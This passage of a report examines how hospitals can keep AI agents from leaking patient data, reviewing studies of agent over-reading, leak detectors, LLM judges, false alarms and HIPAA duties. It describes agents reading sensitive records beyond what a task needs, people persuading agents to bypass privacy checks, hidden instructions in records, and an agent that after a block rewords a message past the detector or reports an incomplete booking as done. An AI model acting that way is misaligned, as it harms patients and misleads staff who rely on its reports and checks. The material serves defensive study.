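These results are an upper bound on how well such checks would work, because the checks relied on the same criteria the researchers used to label the tasks. The researchers labeled a task as requiring identifiers if it involved identity, contact details, insurance, legal identifiers or matching records, then told the two models to allow calls for those purposes and block the rest. The fixed rule used the labels themselves, so it could not make a mistake.

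A hospital's requests are less clear-cut. "Get Ms. Reyes ready for Tuesday" may or may not require her phone number, and nobody has labeled the request in advance. The researchers also measured wrongly blocked calls for only two framings, the plain request and the claimed emergency. They didn't test instructions hidden in a record, or whether an agent would find another route after a blocked call.

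Even the low error rates would matter in a large hospital. If its agents made 10,000 required lookups a day, a check that blocked 0.574% of them would stop about 57. Lee and colleagues recommend letting staff override a block and logging each override, because people may work around a block they can't override.

The fixed rule is the most practical of the three when an agent has a narrow job. An agent that only answers questions about drug interactions doesn't need the identifier tool, so the hospital can leave it out. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) provides separate evidence for hard rules. It tested a rule that blocked every attempt to change data until the agent had logged a verification step. Without the rule, 4.3% of changes came before verification, compared with none of 467 with it. The agent completed 49% of its tasks with the rule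 and 46% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Software can enforce this rule without judging anyone's intent, but that is harder when a rule depends on something like whether a task requires the full chart.

Researchers disagree about whether to check reads at all. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes an audit that skips reads of the user's own mail, files and calendar. This exempts 44 of the 69 tools in its tests. The reasoning is that an unwanted read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something, and auditing every read causes many false alarms. Web page fetches are still audited, because an agent can send data out by putting it in the web address.

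*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes the opposite position for healthcare, arguing that a rule limiting what an agent may see has to be checked before retrieval because filtering afterward is too late. This is a design argument, not a measurement, but it shows that the two sides disagree about what the check is for. Letting reads through is reasonable if the only aim is to stop data from leaving the hospital. If the hospital also wants to limit over-reading, letting reads through would exempt the calls it needs to check.

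### Over-reading in ordinary tasks

In the study by Lee and colleagues, the remaining silent access occurred only when a user pushed for it. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordinary requests, with no attacker and no pressure. The researchers wrote 1,182 cases in 16 fields, including healthcare, and specified beforehand which data each task required. Every case could be completed using only that data.

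In one hospital case, the agent had to report a patient's glucose and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. It could request those two fields by name, or request every field, which would also return the patient's national ID number and home address. In other cases, the agent could read an unrelated file in the same folder, or years of records when the task concerned only today. The researchers counted a case as over-reading if a tool result contained sensitive data outside the specified scope.

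They tested ten models and gave five of them a further run with a privacy instruction that listed the protected types of data:

| Model | Tasks completed | Over-reading | Over-reading with the privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 11.8% |
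| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | Not tested |

The instruction reduced over-reading, but more than half of it remained in every model. Models that completed more tasks tended to over-read more, though GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with less than half the over-reading.

Most of this over-reading could not be seen in the answer to the original request. In Zhang and colleagues' breakdown, the answer disclosed none of the sensitive facts in 64% to 92% of the cases with over-reading, depending on the model. This is close to the 48% to 93% in the silent-access study, even though the tasks, tools and models were different.

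After each task, the researchers switched off the tools and asked the agent about the sensitive fact. In cases with over-reading, the agents disclosed it 79% to 93% of the time. They sometimes disclosed such facts in cases without detected over-reading too, so over-reading may not explain every disclosure. Still, an agent that has read Ms. Reyes's old notes can leak them later in the same conversation, and is much more likely to do so than one that never opened them.

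Ordinary requests caused far more over-reading here than in the silent-access study, probably in part because the tools were designed differently. Lee and colleagues put identifiers behind a separate tool described as restricted. Zhang and colleagues often let agents get necessary and unnecessary data through the same tool, and their basic prompt didn't mention privacy. They also tested older models. A hospital can copy Lee and colleagues' design by giving identifiers, psychotherapy notes and appointment data separate tools. The 52% isn't a forecast, because Zhang and colleagues built every case to include unnecessary data that the agent could read.

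Agents can also receive data they don't need without asking for it. In one *AgentSCOPE* scenario, a woman's assistant has to tell her manager that she is sick. It checks her calendar for the meetings she will miss, and the calendar also returns her fertility appointments. Across 62 scenarios, seven models had a privacy violation at some point in 82% to 94% of cases, but in the final output in only 24% to 40%. The violations include excessive tool results and users oversharing in their own requests, so these figures aren't comparable with the over-reading figures above.

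Keyword matching also did worse than an LLM judge at finding these violations. For GPT-5, keyword matching found a violation in 53% of scenarios, and the judge found one in 82%. But the researchers told the judge which data was appropriate in each scenario, and a hospital's judge would usually lack that information.

### Finding tools that receive too much

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, developed a way to test an agent for excessive sharing before anyone deploys it. It works in four steps:

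1. Software maps which tools can use another tool's output, and lists every chain from a tool that reads private data to one that sends data out.
2. It writes requests that should make the agent run each chain but ask for only a few fields, such as the date and amount of a payment.
3. It marks the other fields when the agent reads them and records which ones reach the sending tool.
4. Three language models vote on whether the sending tool needed each extra field.

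A field is over-exposed if the agent sent it, the user didn't ask for it, and the task didn't require it.

The researchers surveyed 6,675 publicly listed tools and used the results to build four test agents, all running on GPT-5.1. Of 608 chains, 347 (57%) over-exposed data. The researchers tried each chain with five requests, so the share of individual requests that over-exposed data was lower, at 1,158 of 3,035 (38%). They report that 65% of the fields transmitted in those 1,158 requests were over-exposed. The share across all requests would be lower.

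The voting results should be read with some caution. On one sample, the three models working alone wrongly flagged 32, 38 and 42 of 94 harmless fields, but the vote wrongly flagged only four. A majority vote on the same verdicts would have wrongly flagged more than four, because four fields with three wrong votes each and 90 with at most one each account for no more than 102 wrong votes, and the models made 112. The models' verdicts in the vote must therefore have differed from those in the individual tests, so another panel of three models may not perform as well.

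A hospital could use the same method with made-up charts, although none of the four agents did healthcare work. For the booking, the hospital would run the chain from the record search to the insurer's service and check whether the service received anything besides the member number and the type of visit. Lin and colleagues suggest splitting tools that return many fields into narrower ones, or removing unneeded fields before they reach an outside service.

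### Tracking data by origin

The detectors in earlier sections look for patient data in the text of a message, while tracking by origin relies on where the data came from. Software labels a record when the agent reads it, attaches the label to whatever the agent produces from that record, and checks the label whenever the agent tries to write or send something.

Suppose the notes on Ms. Reyes's depression may go to her therapist and her cardiologist, and her coverage record may go to her cardiologist and her insurer. A summary that draws on both inherits both restrictions, so only the cardiologist may receive it:

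{therapist, cardiologist} ∩ {cardiologist, insurer} = {cardiologist}

This holds whether the agent copies the notes, translates them or encodes them, because the label doesn't depend on the wording.

Nobody can reliably tell which inputs a language model used for a given sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that software must therefore assume the output draws on all of them. Once the agent has opened Ms. Reyes's full chart, everything it writes carries the label of her most sensitive note, so it can no longer send the insurer even her member number. This problem, called label explosion, makes the labels useless for telling one message from another.

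Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built a defense called FlowSeal that tries to avoid this problem. Someone first registers each sensitive record, along with its owner and permitted recipients. Code outside the agent then intercepts every attempt to write or send. It allows recipients whom the owner trusts and blocks those on a blacklist. For anyone else, it gives the protected records and the proposed message to a separate language model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked".

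FlowSeal therefore still relies on an LLM judge, but its judge receives more information than the one in *AgentLeak*, which didn't receive the protected values. The judge is also essential. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, the agents completed none of their harmless tasks. When the rule instead allowed every unknown recipient, leakage under one of the attacks rose from 0.5% to 24.9%.

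With all its components enabled, FlowSeal limited leakage to 0–3.3% of sensitive items across eight attacks. Agents using it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of five other defenses. Those defenses relied on prompts, and the researchers found that people can persuade an agent to bypass a privacy check that depends on its own judgment. FlowSeal checks every outgoing call, whether or not the agent recognizes a privacy problem. FlowSeal made each run about 37% slower than with no defense.

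The harmless tasks involved no sensitive data, so the 72.4% doesn't show how FlowSeal would affect a clinic's main work. In a separate test closer to that work, a recipient made a legitimate request for sensitive records, and the owner would consent if asked. Agents using FlowSeal disclosed 32.7% of the items they should have, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defenses, partly because they asked for consent less often. A hospital could probably raise that share by approving routine recipients in advance, though the researchers didn't test that.

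A hospital would have to approve each recipient in advance for specific data. If it marked Ms. Reyes's insurer as trusted for everything, FlowSeal would let the depression notes through without inspecting them. The hospital would need to approve the insurer for her coverage record and leave the notes restricted, so somebody would again have to decide what each recipient may have.

FlowSeal also protects only what someone has registered. In one test it released a health detail because nobody had registered it. Hospitals would face this problem constantly, since patients mention new symptoms in emails and phone calls before anyone adds them to a chart. Registering all incoming text automatically would reduce the problem, but the judge would then have to examine more harmless messages.

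FlowSeal would also be hard to scale, because it treats every registered record as if the agent had already read it. This works when a test scenario has only a handful of records, but a hospital with 2 million patients couldn't give the judge all their records for each message. It would have to limit the comparison to records the agent had opened. Shim and colleagues didn't test prompt injection, so their results don't show how FlowSeal would handle a referral letter with hidden instructions.

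## False alarms in working DLP systems

Real leaks are probably a small share of what a hospital's agents send, so even a good detector can be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose the agents send 100,000 messages a day and 100 of them are leaks. These volumes are assumptions, not measurements. The full detector that El Yagoubi and colleagues tested on agents' messages had a recall of 93.4% and a false-positive rate of 4.8%, which would give:

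true alarms = 100 × 0.934 ≈ 93

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.048 ≈ 4,795

precision = 93 / (93 + 4,795) ≈ 2%

The table also includes two other detectors from the same study and a base rate ten times as high. The strict judge is the study's LLM judge with its threshold raised to 0.85.

| Detector | Alarms with 100 leaks a day | Precision | Alarms with 1,000 leaks a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
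| Full detector | 93 true, 4,795 false | 2% | 934 true, 4,752 false | 16% |
| Strict judge | 79 true, 1,199 false | 6% | 787 true, 1,188 false | 40% |
| Canaries and patterns | 18 true, 200 false | 8% | 180 true, 198 false | 48% |

The published precision figures were far higher, apparently because about half of the test passages were leaks. The strict judge's false-positive rate of 1.2% was measured on only 100 harmless passages, so it reflects about one error.

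*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security alerts, credits Axelsson with formalizing this problem and describes it as still a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later. At 100 leaks a day, the full detector's false-positive rate would have to fall from 4.8% to about 0.09%, or one false alarm for every 1,070 harmless messages, for half of its alarms to be correct.

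If a person needs five minutes to check an alarm (also an assumption), checking the full detector's 4,888 daily alarms would take 407 hours, the work of about 51 people. The 218 alarms from canaries and patterns would take about 18 hours. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security teams, puts security alerts of all kinds at roughly 100 a day for the median organization and nearly 1,000 for the largest ones, though some reports give far higher numbers.

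A false-positive rate also depends heavily on the harmless text in the test. Patterns and canaries wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless passages in *AgentLeak*, but Dobrovolskyi's 48 patterns wrongly flagged 12.8% of harmless documents, some of which were designed to resemble sensitive ones. At the 12.8% rate, the hospital would get almost 12,800 false alarms a day from patterns alone.

### What public audits found

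Good public data on false alarms in hospitals' DLP systems are scarce. The most careful accounts come from US federal auditors and cover employees at other kinds of organizations.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) has audited DLP at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, several times. According to TIGTA's *The First Phase of the Data Loss Prevention Solution* (2019), the IRS began with rules for Social Security numbers and soon found that nine-digit zip codes also matched. It wrote exclusions for data it had shown to be harmless and for certain websites. Over two weeks in May 2018, the system still flagged 1,561 potential incidents for staff to review, or about 111 a day. TIGTA checked 56 of them and found that staff had handled them all correctly, but it didn't report how many were false alarms.

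Maintaining and expanding these rules took more work than the IRS had expected. This contributed to years of delay for the two other parts of the system, which were to cover stored files and employees' own computers.

All three parts were running by the time TIGTA published *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve the Data Loss Prevention Solution* (2024). Together they recorded 444,734 incidents in 2023. That was more than 1,200 a day and 27% more than in 2022. This audit doesn't give the share of false alarms either.

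A system can raise many alarms without catching most leaks. The IRS system blocked some of the auditors' mock taxpayer data but let some out. The audit also describes a contractor who stole thousands of wealthy taxpayers' returns and disclosed them in 2020, despite the DLP system. The auditors therefore recommended stricter rules, which could cause more alarms. The audit's online record lists that recommendation as open.

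The NASA inspector general's audit *NASA's Privacy Program* (2023) reports that NASA tried Microsoft's DLP tool in 2019 under a license that limited how far it could adjust the rules. The security team couldn't handle the resulting false positives, and NASA gave up on the attempt. By 2023, NASA had a better version ready but hadn't decided who would respond to its alerts, so it still relied on people to report their own mistakes, of which they reported 118 in 18 months.

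An organization can also reduce false alarms so far that it misses an obvious leak. In April 2015, a Wisconsin state employee emailed a report containing 638 veterans' names and 416 Social Security numbers to 186 people, at least 40 of whom had no right to it. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) ran the email system. According to VA OIG's *Review of Alleged Breach of Privacy and Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information* (2016), the VA had set its filter to ignore nine-digit numbers without dashes because its contracts, support tickets and classes also had nine-digit numbers. The emailed report listed the Social Security numbers without dashes, under the heading "file number", which the filter didn't recognize either. The filter had worked as the VA configured it, although state investigators concluded that it had malfunctioned.

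The VA then tested a rule that flagged nine digits if certain keywords were also present. A VA official told the auditors that the rule more than doubled the success rate, with almost no false positives. This result is encouraging, but it is the agency's own account and includes no counts.

Other organizations leave DLP in monitor-only mode, which records matches but lets messages through. Minnesota's state IT agency, MNIT, describes its DLP service as on for all state agencies "in a monitoring capacity only". The service scans for health records, among other things. Monitoring shows an organization how often its rules are wrong before they can interrupt anyone's work, but it can't stop the first leak.

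### Hospitals, vendors and AI agents

The clearest hospital figure comes from a customer story by Forcepoint, a DLP vendor. IT staff at a UK hospital had to investigate 6,000 to 10,000 security incidents a month, and after "rigorous filtering" only 10 to 20 went to the manager responsible for patient information. The filtering removed at least 99.7% of the incidents. Forcepoint doesn't report whether anyone checked the discarded ones for real leaks, and it would have little reason to publicize a check that went badly.

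Vendор surveys provide broader but weaker evidence. Cyberhaven (2026) surveyed 300 security leaders and reports that 51% of DLP alerts are false positives on average and that 65% of teams feel overwhelmed by harmless alerts. Cyberhaven blames tools that inspect only content, and it sells an alternative. *Organizations Struggle to Manage Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Alert Noise*, a brief by industry analysts (Thiemann, Marsh and Lundell, 2025), similarly reports that teams often lack the time to go through alerts or the context to resolve them quickly.

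Uber has published the closest thing to field data on agents. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, describe a system that monitors coding agents on employees' laptops, covering more than 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts sorted its alerts into three groups:

| Analysts' label | Share of alerts | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 34% | An exposed password or access key |
| Correct but not malicious | 17% | Uber's own security tests |
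| False alarm | 49% | A long session involving many files |

Uber's staff soon received more alerts about passwords and keys than they could review by hand. By the time they saw an alert, the secret had often already left the company. Uber therefore added a check that runs before a prompt reaches the agent. It uses regular expressions and a measure of how random a string looks. It correctly identified 206 secrets and wrongly flagged six other strings, for a precision of 97.2%.

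Hospitals shouldn't expect the same precision for patient data, because access keys are often long random strings, sometimes with a fixed prefix, while a record number is short and a diagnosis is ordinary language. Li and colleagues don't report how many secrets the check missed.

Uber's precision of 34% and the survey's implied 49% are both far above the 2% in the opening calculation. One likely reason is that teams adjust their rules until they can cope with the alarms, which raises precision but may lower recall. The base rate may also be higher, because careless sharing of passwords is common. A "true" alert may mean only that the message contained sensitive data, not that sending it was wrong.

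A system's false alarm rate can change greatly depending on whether it includes correct matches on legitimate activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams narrow their detection rules, cites measurements from a security center that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts of all kinds a day. Only 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. Another 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason.

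### What causes false alarms on health data

The Cloud Security Alliance's healthcare guide blames static rules and keyword matching for high false-positive rates, but it gives no figures. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe their detector's typical false positives as harmless identifiers in a structured format. Hospitals produce a lot of text like that:

- **Diagnosis codes.** C20 is the US code for rectal cancer, but it could also be a room number. A pattern for one letter and two digits also matches "vitamin B12". Checking a list of valid codes would rule out B12 but not C20.
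- **Drug names.** They appear in purchase orders, stock lists and treatment guidelines as well as in charts.
- **Staff names.** Nearly all the names in the Oxford benchmark's records belonged to staff. A rule that looks for a name near a drug would flag "Dr. Patel ordered 40 boxes of metformin".
- **Provider numbers.** US clinicians have a ten-digit National Provider Identifier, which is public and appears on claims and referrals. If a hospital's record numbers also have ten digits, a pattern based on length will match both.
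- **Test data.** Software teams use made-up patients with realistic numbers, and security teams plant canaries that resemble real records. Dobrovolskyi's patterns similarly mistook placeholder keys in tutorials for real ones.

Authorized disclosures are probably a bigger problem than any of these. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 daily messages, such as referrals, insurance claims and letters to patients, properly contain PHI. A detector that recognized PHI perfectly but didn't check whether each disclosure was authorized would flag all 20,000, along with the 100 leaks. Its precision would be 0.5%, worse than the full detector's 2% in the opening calculation.

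The 4.8% false-positive rate may not apply to a clinic, because the judge in *AgentLeak* wasn't given each task's permissions. If a hospital's harmless messages contain more authorized PHI than the harmless test passages did, the rate will be higher.

### Narrower rules

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to require more evidence before raising one. Cisco's *Best Practices for the Data Loss Protection Policy* explains that many of Cisco's built-in rules trigger on a single match in a file by default, and that a higher threshold produces fewer false positives. A hospital can also require a record number and a keyword to appear together, as the VA did.

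Each added condition also removes some real leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that a keyword requirement eliminated 90% of the false alarms from canaries and patterns and 30% of the true ones. About 13 true and 20 false alarms a day would remain. Precision would rise from 8% to 39%, but the detector would miss 87 of the 100 leaks. A count threshold may remove even more real leaks when agents handle one patient at a time.

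Administrators can also narrow a rule by adding exclusions. Microsoft's *Manage and respond to data loss prevention policy violations* gives the example of a company whose product numbers resemble European tax identification numbers. Users report the matches as false positives, and an administrator excludes anything that fits the product-number format. In a hospital, exclusions could prevent false alarms about suppliers' order numbers.

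To avoid false alarms on National Provider Identifiers, a hospital could exclude every ten-digit number that passes the identifiers' check-digit test. But if its patient record numbers also have ten digits, up to one in ten would pass by chance, and the detector would miss them. Excluding only the numbers in the public registry would avoid most of these misses.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. Each may be reasonable when someone adds it, but people usually don't record whether an attacker could deliberately meet its conditions. An exclusion based on a file name is weak because anyone can choose a file name, while one based on a protected system location is relatively safe because few people can write there.

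An exclusion for an agent shouldn't depend on anything the agent writes, such as a subject line or a note that the patient has consented. Manipulated instructions could make the agent write text that triggers the exclusion, and the agent could also write it by accident. An exclusion based on a destination that the agent can't change is safer. Giving every exclusion an owner and an expiry date would also help, because somebody would then have to decide whether the hospital still needs it.

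### Patient tables and recipient lists

Exact-data fingerprinting eliminates most alarms about numbers that don't belong to a patient. In a 2017 report on healthcare DLP, KLAS Research, which collects customers' ratings of health software, found that every product needed a period of tuning to identify PHI and reduce false positives. It singled out Digital Guardian as very accurate at identifying PHI because of its fingerprinting and rules. The report is old and gives no error rates, but this finding is consistent with how fingerprinting works.

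Fingerprinting doesn't prevent false alarms about authorized disclosures, because those contain real patients' data. When the clinic's agent sends Ms. Reyes's member number to her insurer, the number matches her record in the patient table and triggers an alarm. A hospital that switched from patterns to fingerprints might find that nearly all its remaining alarms involved real patients' data but were still harmless.

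Rules about recipients reduce false alarms. Suppose the hospital's list of approved recipients covers 98% of the 20,000 messages that properly contain PHI. With this list, the perfect PHI detector would raise 400 false alarms a day instead of 20,000. But if 30 of the 100 leaks also went to approved recipients, it would miss them. Precision would be 70 / 470, or about 15%, and recall would drop from 100% to 70%.

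The missed leaks would include an insurer receiving a whole chart when it needed only a member number. The hospital could catch some of them by approving each recipient only for particular data, as it would have to with FlowSeal. More detailed permissions take more work to maintain, and any that are missing or out of date cause new false alarms. For example, every referral to a new specialist would trigger an alarm until the hospital added that specialist to the list.

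The list also has to identify recipients reliably. An email domain may cover both a hospital's cardiologists and its fundraising office, and a single web service may receive data for hundreds of clinics. For tool calls, the hospital can tie the permission to a fixed service and account that the agent can't change.

### Adding a second judge

A hospital can also keep a sensitive detector and have a second one check its alarms. If an LLM judge cleared 95% of the full detector's false alarms and kept 93% of the true ones, about 87 true and 240 false alarms would remain each day, raising precision from 2% to 27%. If the judge cleared only half of the false alarms, precision would be 3.5%, so the result depends mostly on the share of false alarms it clears.

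Similar judges tend to make the same mistakes. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared three small models on 240 passages, and each was wrong about 5% to 7% of the time. If their errors were independent, any two would both be wrong on 0.3% to 0.4% of passages. Their reported agreement implies that both were wrong on about 1.3% to 3.2%, at least three times as often. A second judge of the same kind would therefore clear fewer false alarms than its individual score suggests.

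It is better to give the second judge information that the first one lacked. In Uber's system, GPT-4o screens every session and clears the ones that look harmless. Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the rest and can look up a tool's source code, known methods of attack and company policy. Li and colleagues tested the system on 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious:

| Set-up | Recall | False alarms | Average time per task |
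|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 66.7% | 0 | 18.5 seconds |
| Second stage only | 80.5% | 2 | 28.1 seconds |

The first stage saved time and money but missed some attacks. When both stages must flag a message, overall recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the second stage's recall on the messages passed to it. These figures imply that the first stage passed on only about 83% of the attacks that the second would have caught, even though Li and colleagues had instructed it to pass on anything doubtful.

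Zero false alarms is also weak evidence of a low false-positive rate when the test included only 260 harmless tasks. The true rate could be as high as about 1.1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean more than 1,100 false alarms in the hospital example. To show that its own rate is below 0.1%, a hospital would need to test about 3,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

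Access to source code made the largest difference to Uber's second stage, and recall fell to 57.1% without it. Removing the policy lookup changed almost nothing, apparently because most of the attacks were obvious without it. Permissions would probably matter much more in a hospital, where a proper referral and a leak may contain the same text. The tests also covered many kinds of attack on agents besides data leaks, and used models that are now old.

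The second stage took about 30 seconds for each session it investigated. If the full detector sent 4.9% of a hospital's messages to the second stage, the average delay across all messages would be about 1.5 seconds, but each flagged message would wait half a minute. That wait is acceptable for an appointment letter, but a nurse waiting for an answer about a drug interaction would notice it, particularly if the agent triggered several checks in a row.

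### When a detector blocks a legitimate message

A false alarm in monitor-only mode wastes a reviewer's time. If the detector blocks messages, a false alarm can also stop an agent partway through a task. Suppose a booking takes five messages and the detector wrongly blocks 4.8% of harmless ones, independently. The chance that it blocks at least one is

1 − 0.952⁵ ≈ 22%

At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the chance is about 1%. Blocks aren't independent, though, because an agent that always uses the same template will trigger the same rule each time. Some kinds of task would then nearly always fail and others never would. This makes the cause easier to find, but it could leave a clinic unable to send any referrals until someone fixes the rule.

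After the block, the agent may stop and tell staff, which is the safest outcome. It may skip the blocked step and report that the booking is complete, in which case Ms. Reyes could arrive for a visit that her insurer never approved. Or it may reword the message and try again. The new version might get past the detector with the same patient data in it, even though neither the agent nor its user meant to evade detection. The software around the agent should therefore treat a block as final until a person reviews it, and record the task as incomplete.

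These are predictions based on how agents and detectors work. The agent tests described earlier measured completed tasks, not delayed treatment or patient harm, so we can't tell from them how often a false block would affect someone's care.

At 100 leaks a day, the full detector would block about 51 legitimate messages for every leak it stopped. Blocking would therefore be worthwhile only if an average leak did more than about 51 times as much harm as an average false block. That could easily be true of a file of 10,000 patients going to an unknown address. It is much less likely for a referral to a cardiologist the hospital works with every week, because a false block could delay treatment, while a real leak would usually mean that a colleague had received too much of the chart.

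A hospital could block bulk transfers and messages to unfamiliar recipients, and let routine treatment messages through while logging them for later review. Other messages could wait for a person to approve them, if someone is available. At five minutes each, one person can review about 96 messages in an eight-hour day. If many more arrive, they will wait until the next day or the reviewer will start approving them without reading them.

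## What the law requires hospitals to prevent, detect and report

HIPAA limits who may receive patient data and requires hospitals to record and review activity in their systems. It doesn't require data loss prevention by name or set a minimum recall for leak detectors. A hospital that wants to treat a leak as harmless bears the burden of proof, and for an AI agent most of the evidence is in logs that someone had to set up before the leak.

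### Who HIPAA binds

HIPAA's privacy and security rules apply to health plans, most healthcare providers, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data between formats. According to Groom Law Group's *Reproductive Health Care New HIPAA Restrictions Compliance Checklist* (2024), "health plan" includes an employer's group health plan. If Ms. Reyes's employer has such a plan, HIPAA applies to the plan but not to the personnel office, so it does not protect her from what that office does with a misdirected message.

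The rules also bind business associates, which are companies that create, receive, maintain or transmit PHI on behalf of one of these organizations. A contractor that runs a clinic's agents is a business associate. The company whose model processes the prompts is also one if the prompts contain PHI, as are subcontractors further down the chain. One booking agent may involve an agent vendor, a cloud host, a model provider and a logging service. Each company in that chain needs a written contract, called a business associate agreement, that limits what it may do with the data and requires it to protect the data and report breaches.

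An exemption covers companies that only carry data, such as phone companies, but it is narrow. A model gateway that stores prompts wouldn't qualify. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, treats even a cloud host that stores only encrypted records and has no decryption key as a business associate.

Apps that patients choose for themselves are usually outside HIPAA. A new Privacy Rule that HHS published in November 2026 defines "personal health applications". *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) describes these as consumer-directed apps that neither covered organizations nor their business associates manage. If Ms. Reyes asks the clinic to send her chart to such an AI app, the transfer is lawful, and HIPAA no longer protects the copy in the app.

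### When patient data stops being PHI

HIPAA offers two routes to de-identification, after which its limits on use and disclosure no longer apply.

The first is expert determination, in which a person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude and document that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is very small. HHS sets no number for "very small". This method works for a research dataset with known contents and known users, but it is hard to apply to an agent because an expert cannot examine messages the agent has not yet written.

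The second route, called Safe Harbor, requires a hospital to remove 18 types of identifier of the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household members. The table groups them by how a detector might find them.

| How a detector might find them | Identifiers on the HIPAA list |
|---|---|
| By a common written form | Phone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; Social Security numbers; web addresses; IP addresses |
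| By a local form or a table of real values | Medical record numbers; health plan member numbers; account numbers; certificate and license numbers; vehicle identifiers, including license plates; device identifiers and serial numbers |
| By context or a table of real values | Names; places smaller than a state; dates related to the person, except the year, and ages over 89 |
| By analyzing images, sound or other non-text data | Fingerprints, voiceprints and other biometric identifiers; full-face photographs and similar images |
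| By no fixed method | Any other unique number, characteristic or code |

The first three digits of a zip code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people.

The last item on the list makes the legal definition wider than most detectors' rules. HHS's guidance gives the example of a record that lists a patient's job as the current president of a named university. A record also fails Safe Harbor if the hospital actually knows that the remaining facts could identify the patient. So the clinic could hardly argue that the earlier message to Ms. Reyes's employer about "the new accountant" was de-identified.

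A hospital should handle the hashed patient table it uses for exact-data fingerprinting as PHI. Safe Harbor doesn't allow a hospital to keep a code derived from a patient's own details, and HHS's guidance treats a hash made without a secret key as an identifying element.

### What the minimum necessary standard covers

The minimum necessary standard has an exception for treatment, but it covers only disclosures to healthcare providers and requests by them. The standard still applies when a hospital uses its own records internally for treatment, so the hospital's role-based access limits apply to doctors and nurses too.

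When booking the appointment, the clinic may send the cardiologist as much of Ms. Reyes's chart as treatment calls for. Checking her coverage is a payment task, so the clinic must limit what it sends the insurer. That limit doesn't apply to what the clinic discloses to Ms. Reyes herself.

Under the standard, a hospital may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it can justify needing all of it. The hospital can write that justification into its policy for attending physicians, but it would struggle to write one for a booking agent, so the agent's role should probably exclude clinical notes.

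For routine disclosures, a hospital can adopt a standard protocol. A coverage check that an agent runs 200 times a day is routine, and the protocol can list the permitted fields. Under the Privacy Rule, a hospital is supposed to review other disclosures individually, against criteria it has set beforehand. That is hard to do when an unattended agent composes a new request for each task. A hospital could let agents send only what a protocol covers and have them pass anything else to a person for review.

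The new Privacy Rule will increase the number of lawful recipients of PHI. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as January 19, 2027, and Pennic reports that organizations then have 180 days to comply. Gayed (2026) reports in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* that the rule lets hospitals and insurers coordinate a patient's care by disclosing PHI, without the patient's authorization, to social services agencies, community organizations and home-based care providers. The rule also cuts the time limit for giving patients their own records from 30 days to 15. A detector that treats a housing agency or a patient's app as suspicious will therefore cause more false alarms, and a blocked transfer will use up a larger share of the time limit.

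Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* describes how the 2021 proposal behind this rule also included an exception to the minimum necessary standard for care coordination and case management. A hospital should check the final wording of that provision before relaxing any limit on an agent.

### Records with stricter rules

Records from federally assisted programs that treat substance use disorders come under a separate regulation, 42 CFR Part 2. It generally requires the patient's written consent even for disclosures that HIPAA allows without it, such as those for treatment or payment. Since a revision in 2024, one consent can cover all future disclosures for treatment, payment and healthcare operations. A hospital that receives records under such a consent can mostly pass them on under HIPAA's rules, but it can't use them in legal proceedings against the patient without specific consent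 or a court order. Mondaq's *Critical Deadline to Update Notices of Privacy Practices* notes that some of the changes apply to every organization covered by HIPAA, because many receive these records from treatment programs.

The sentence "She completed treatment for alcohol dependence" may come under Part 2 if an agent took it from a treatment program's records, but under HIPAA alone if her family doctor wrote it after talking to her. A detector would need a label showing where the sentence came from to apply the right rule.

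HIPAA itself gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, and disclosing them usually requires the patient's specific authorization. But the term covers only notes that a therapist writes about counseling sessions and keeps apart from the main record, so the notes on depression in Ms. Reyes's ordinary chart don't qualify.

### What the Security Rule requires

HIPAA's Security Rule covers PHI in electronic form. Several of its duties apply directly to agents:

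- Risk analysis. A hospital must assess the risks to its electronic PHI accurately and thoroughly, then reduce them to a reasonable level. An assessment that predates the hospital's agents can't meet this duty for them.
- Access control. Systems must admit only "those persons or software programs that have been granted access rights". An agent is a software program, so the hospital must decide what it can open.
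- Audit controls. The hospital must have some means of recording and examining activity in systems that contain or use electronic PHI.
- Activity review. Someone must regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports.

The rule also requires a unique name or number for each user. If five agents and a nurse share one login, the hospital can't tell from the access log which of them opened Ms. Reyes's chart. Even separate logins don't show why an agent opened it. Lee and colleagues recommend that hospitals' existing access logs record each agent's tool calls along with the task and purpose, which is more than the rule explicitly requires.

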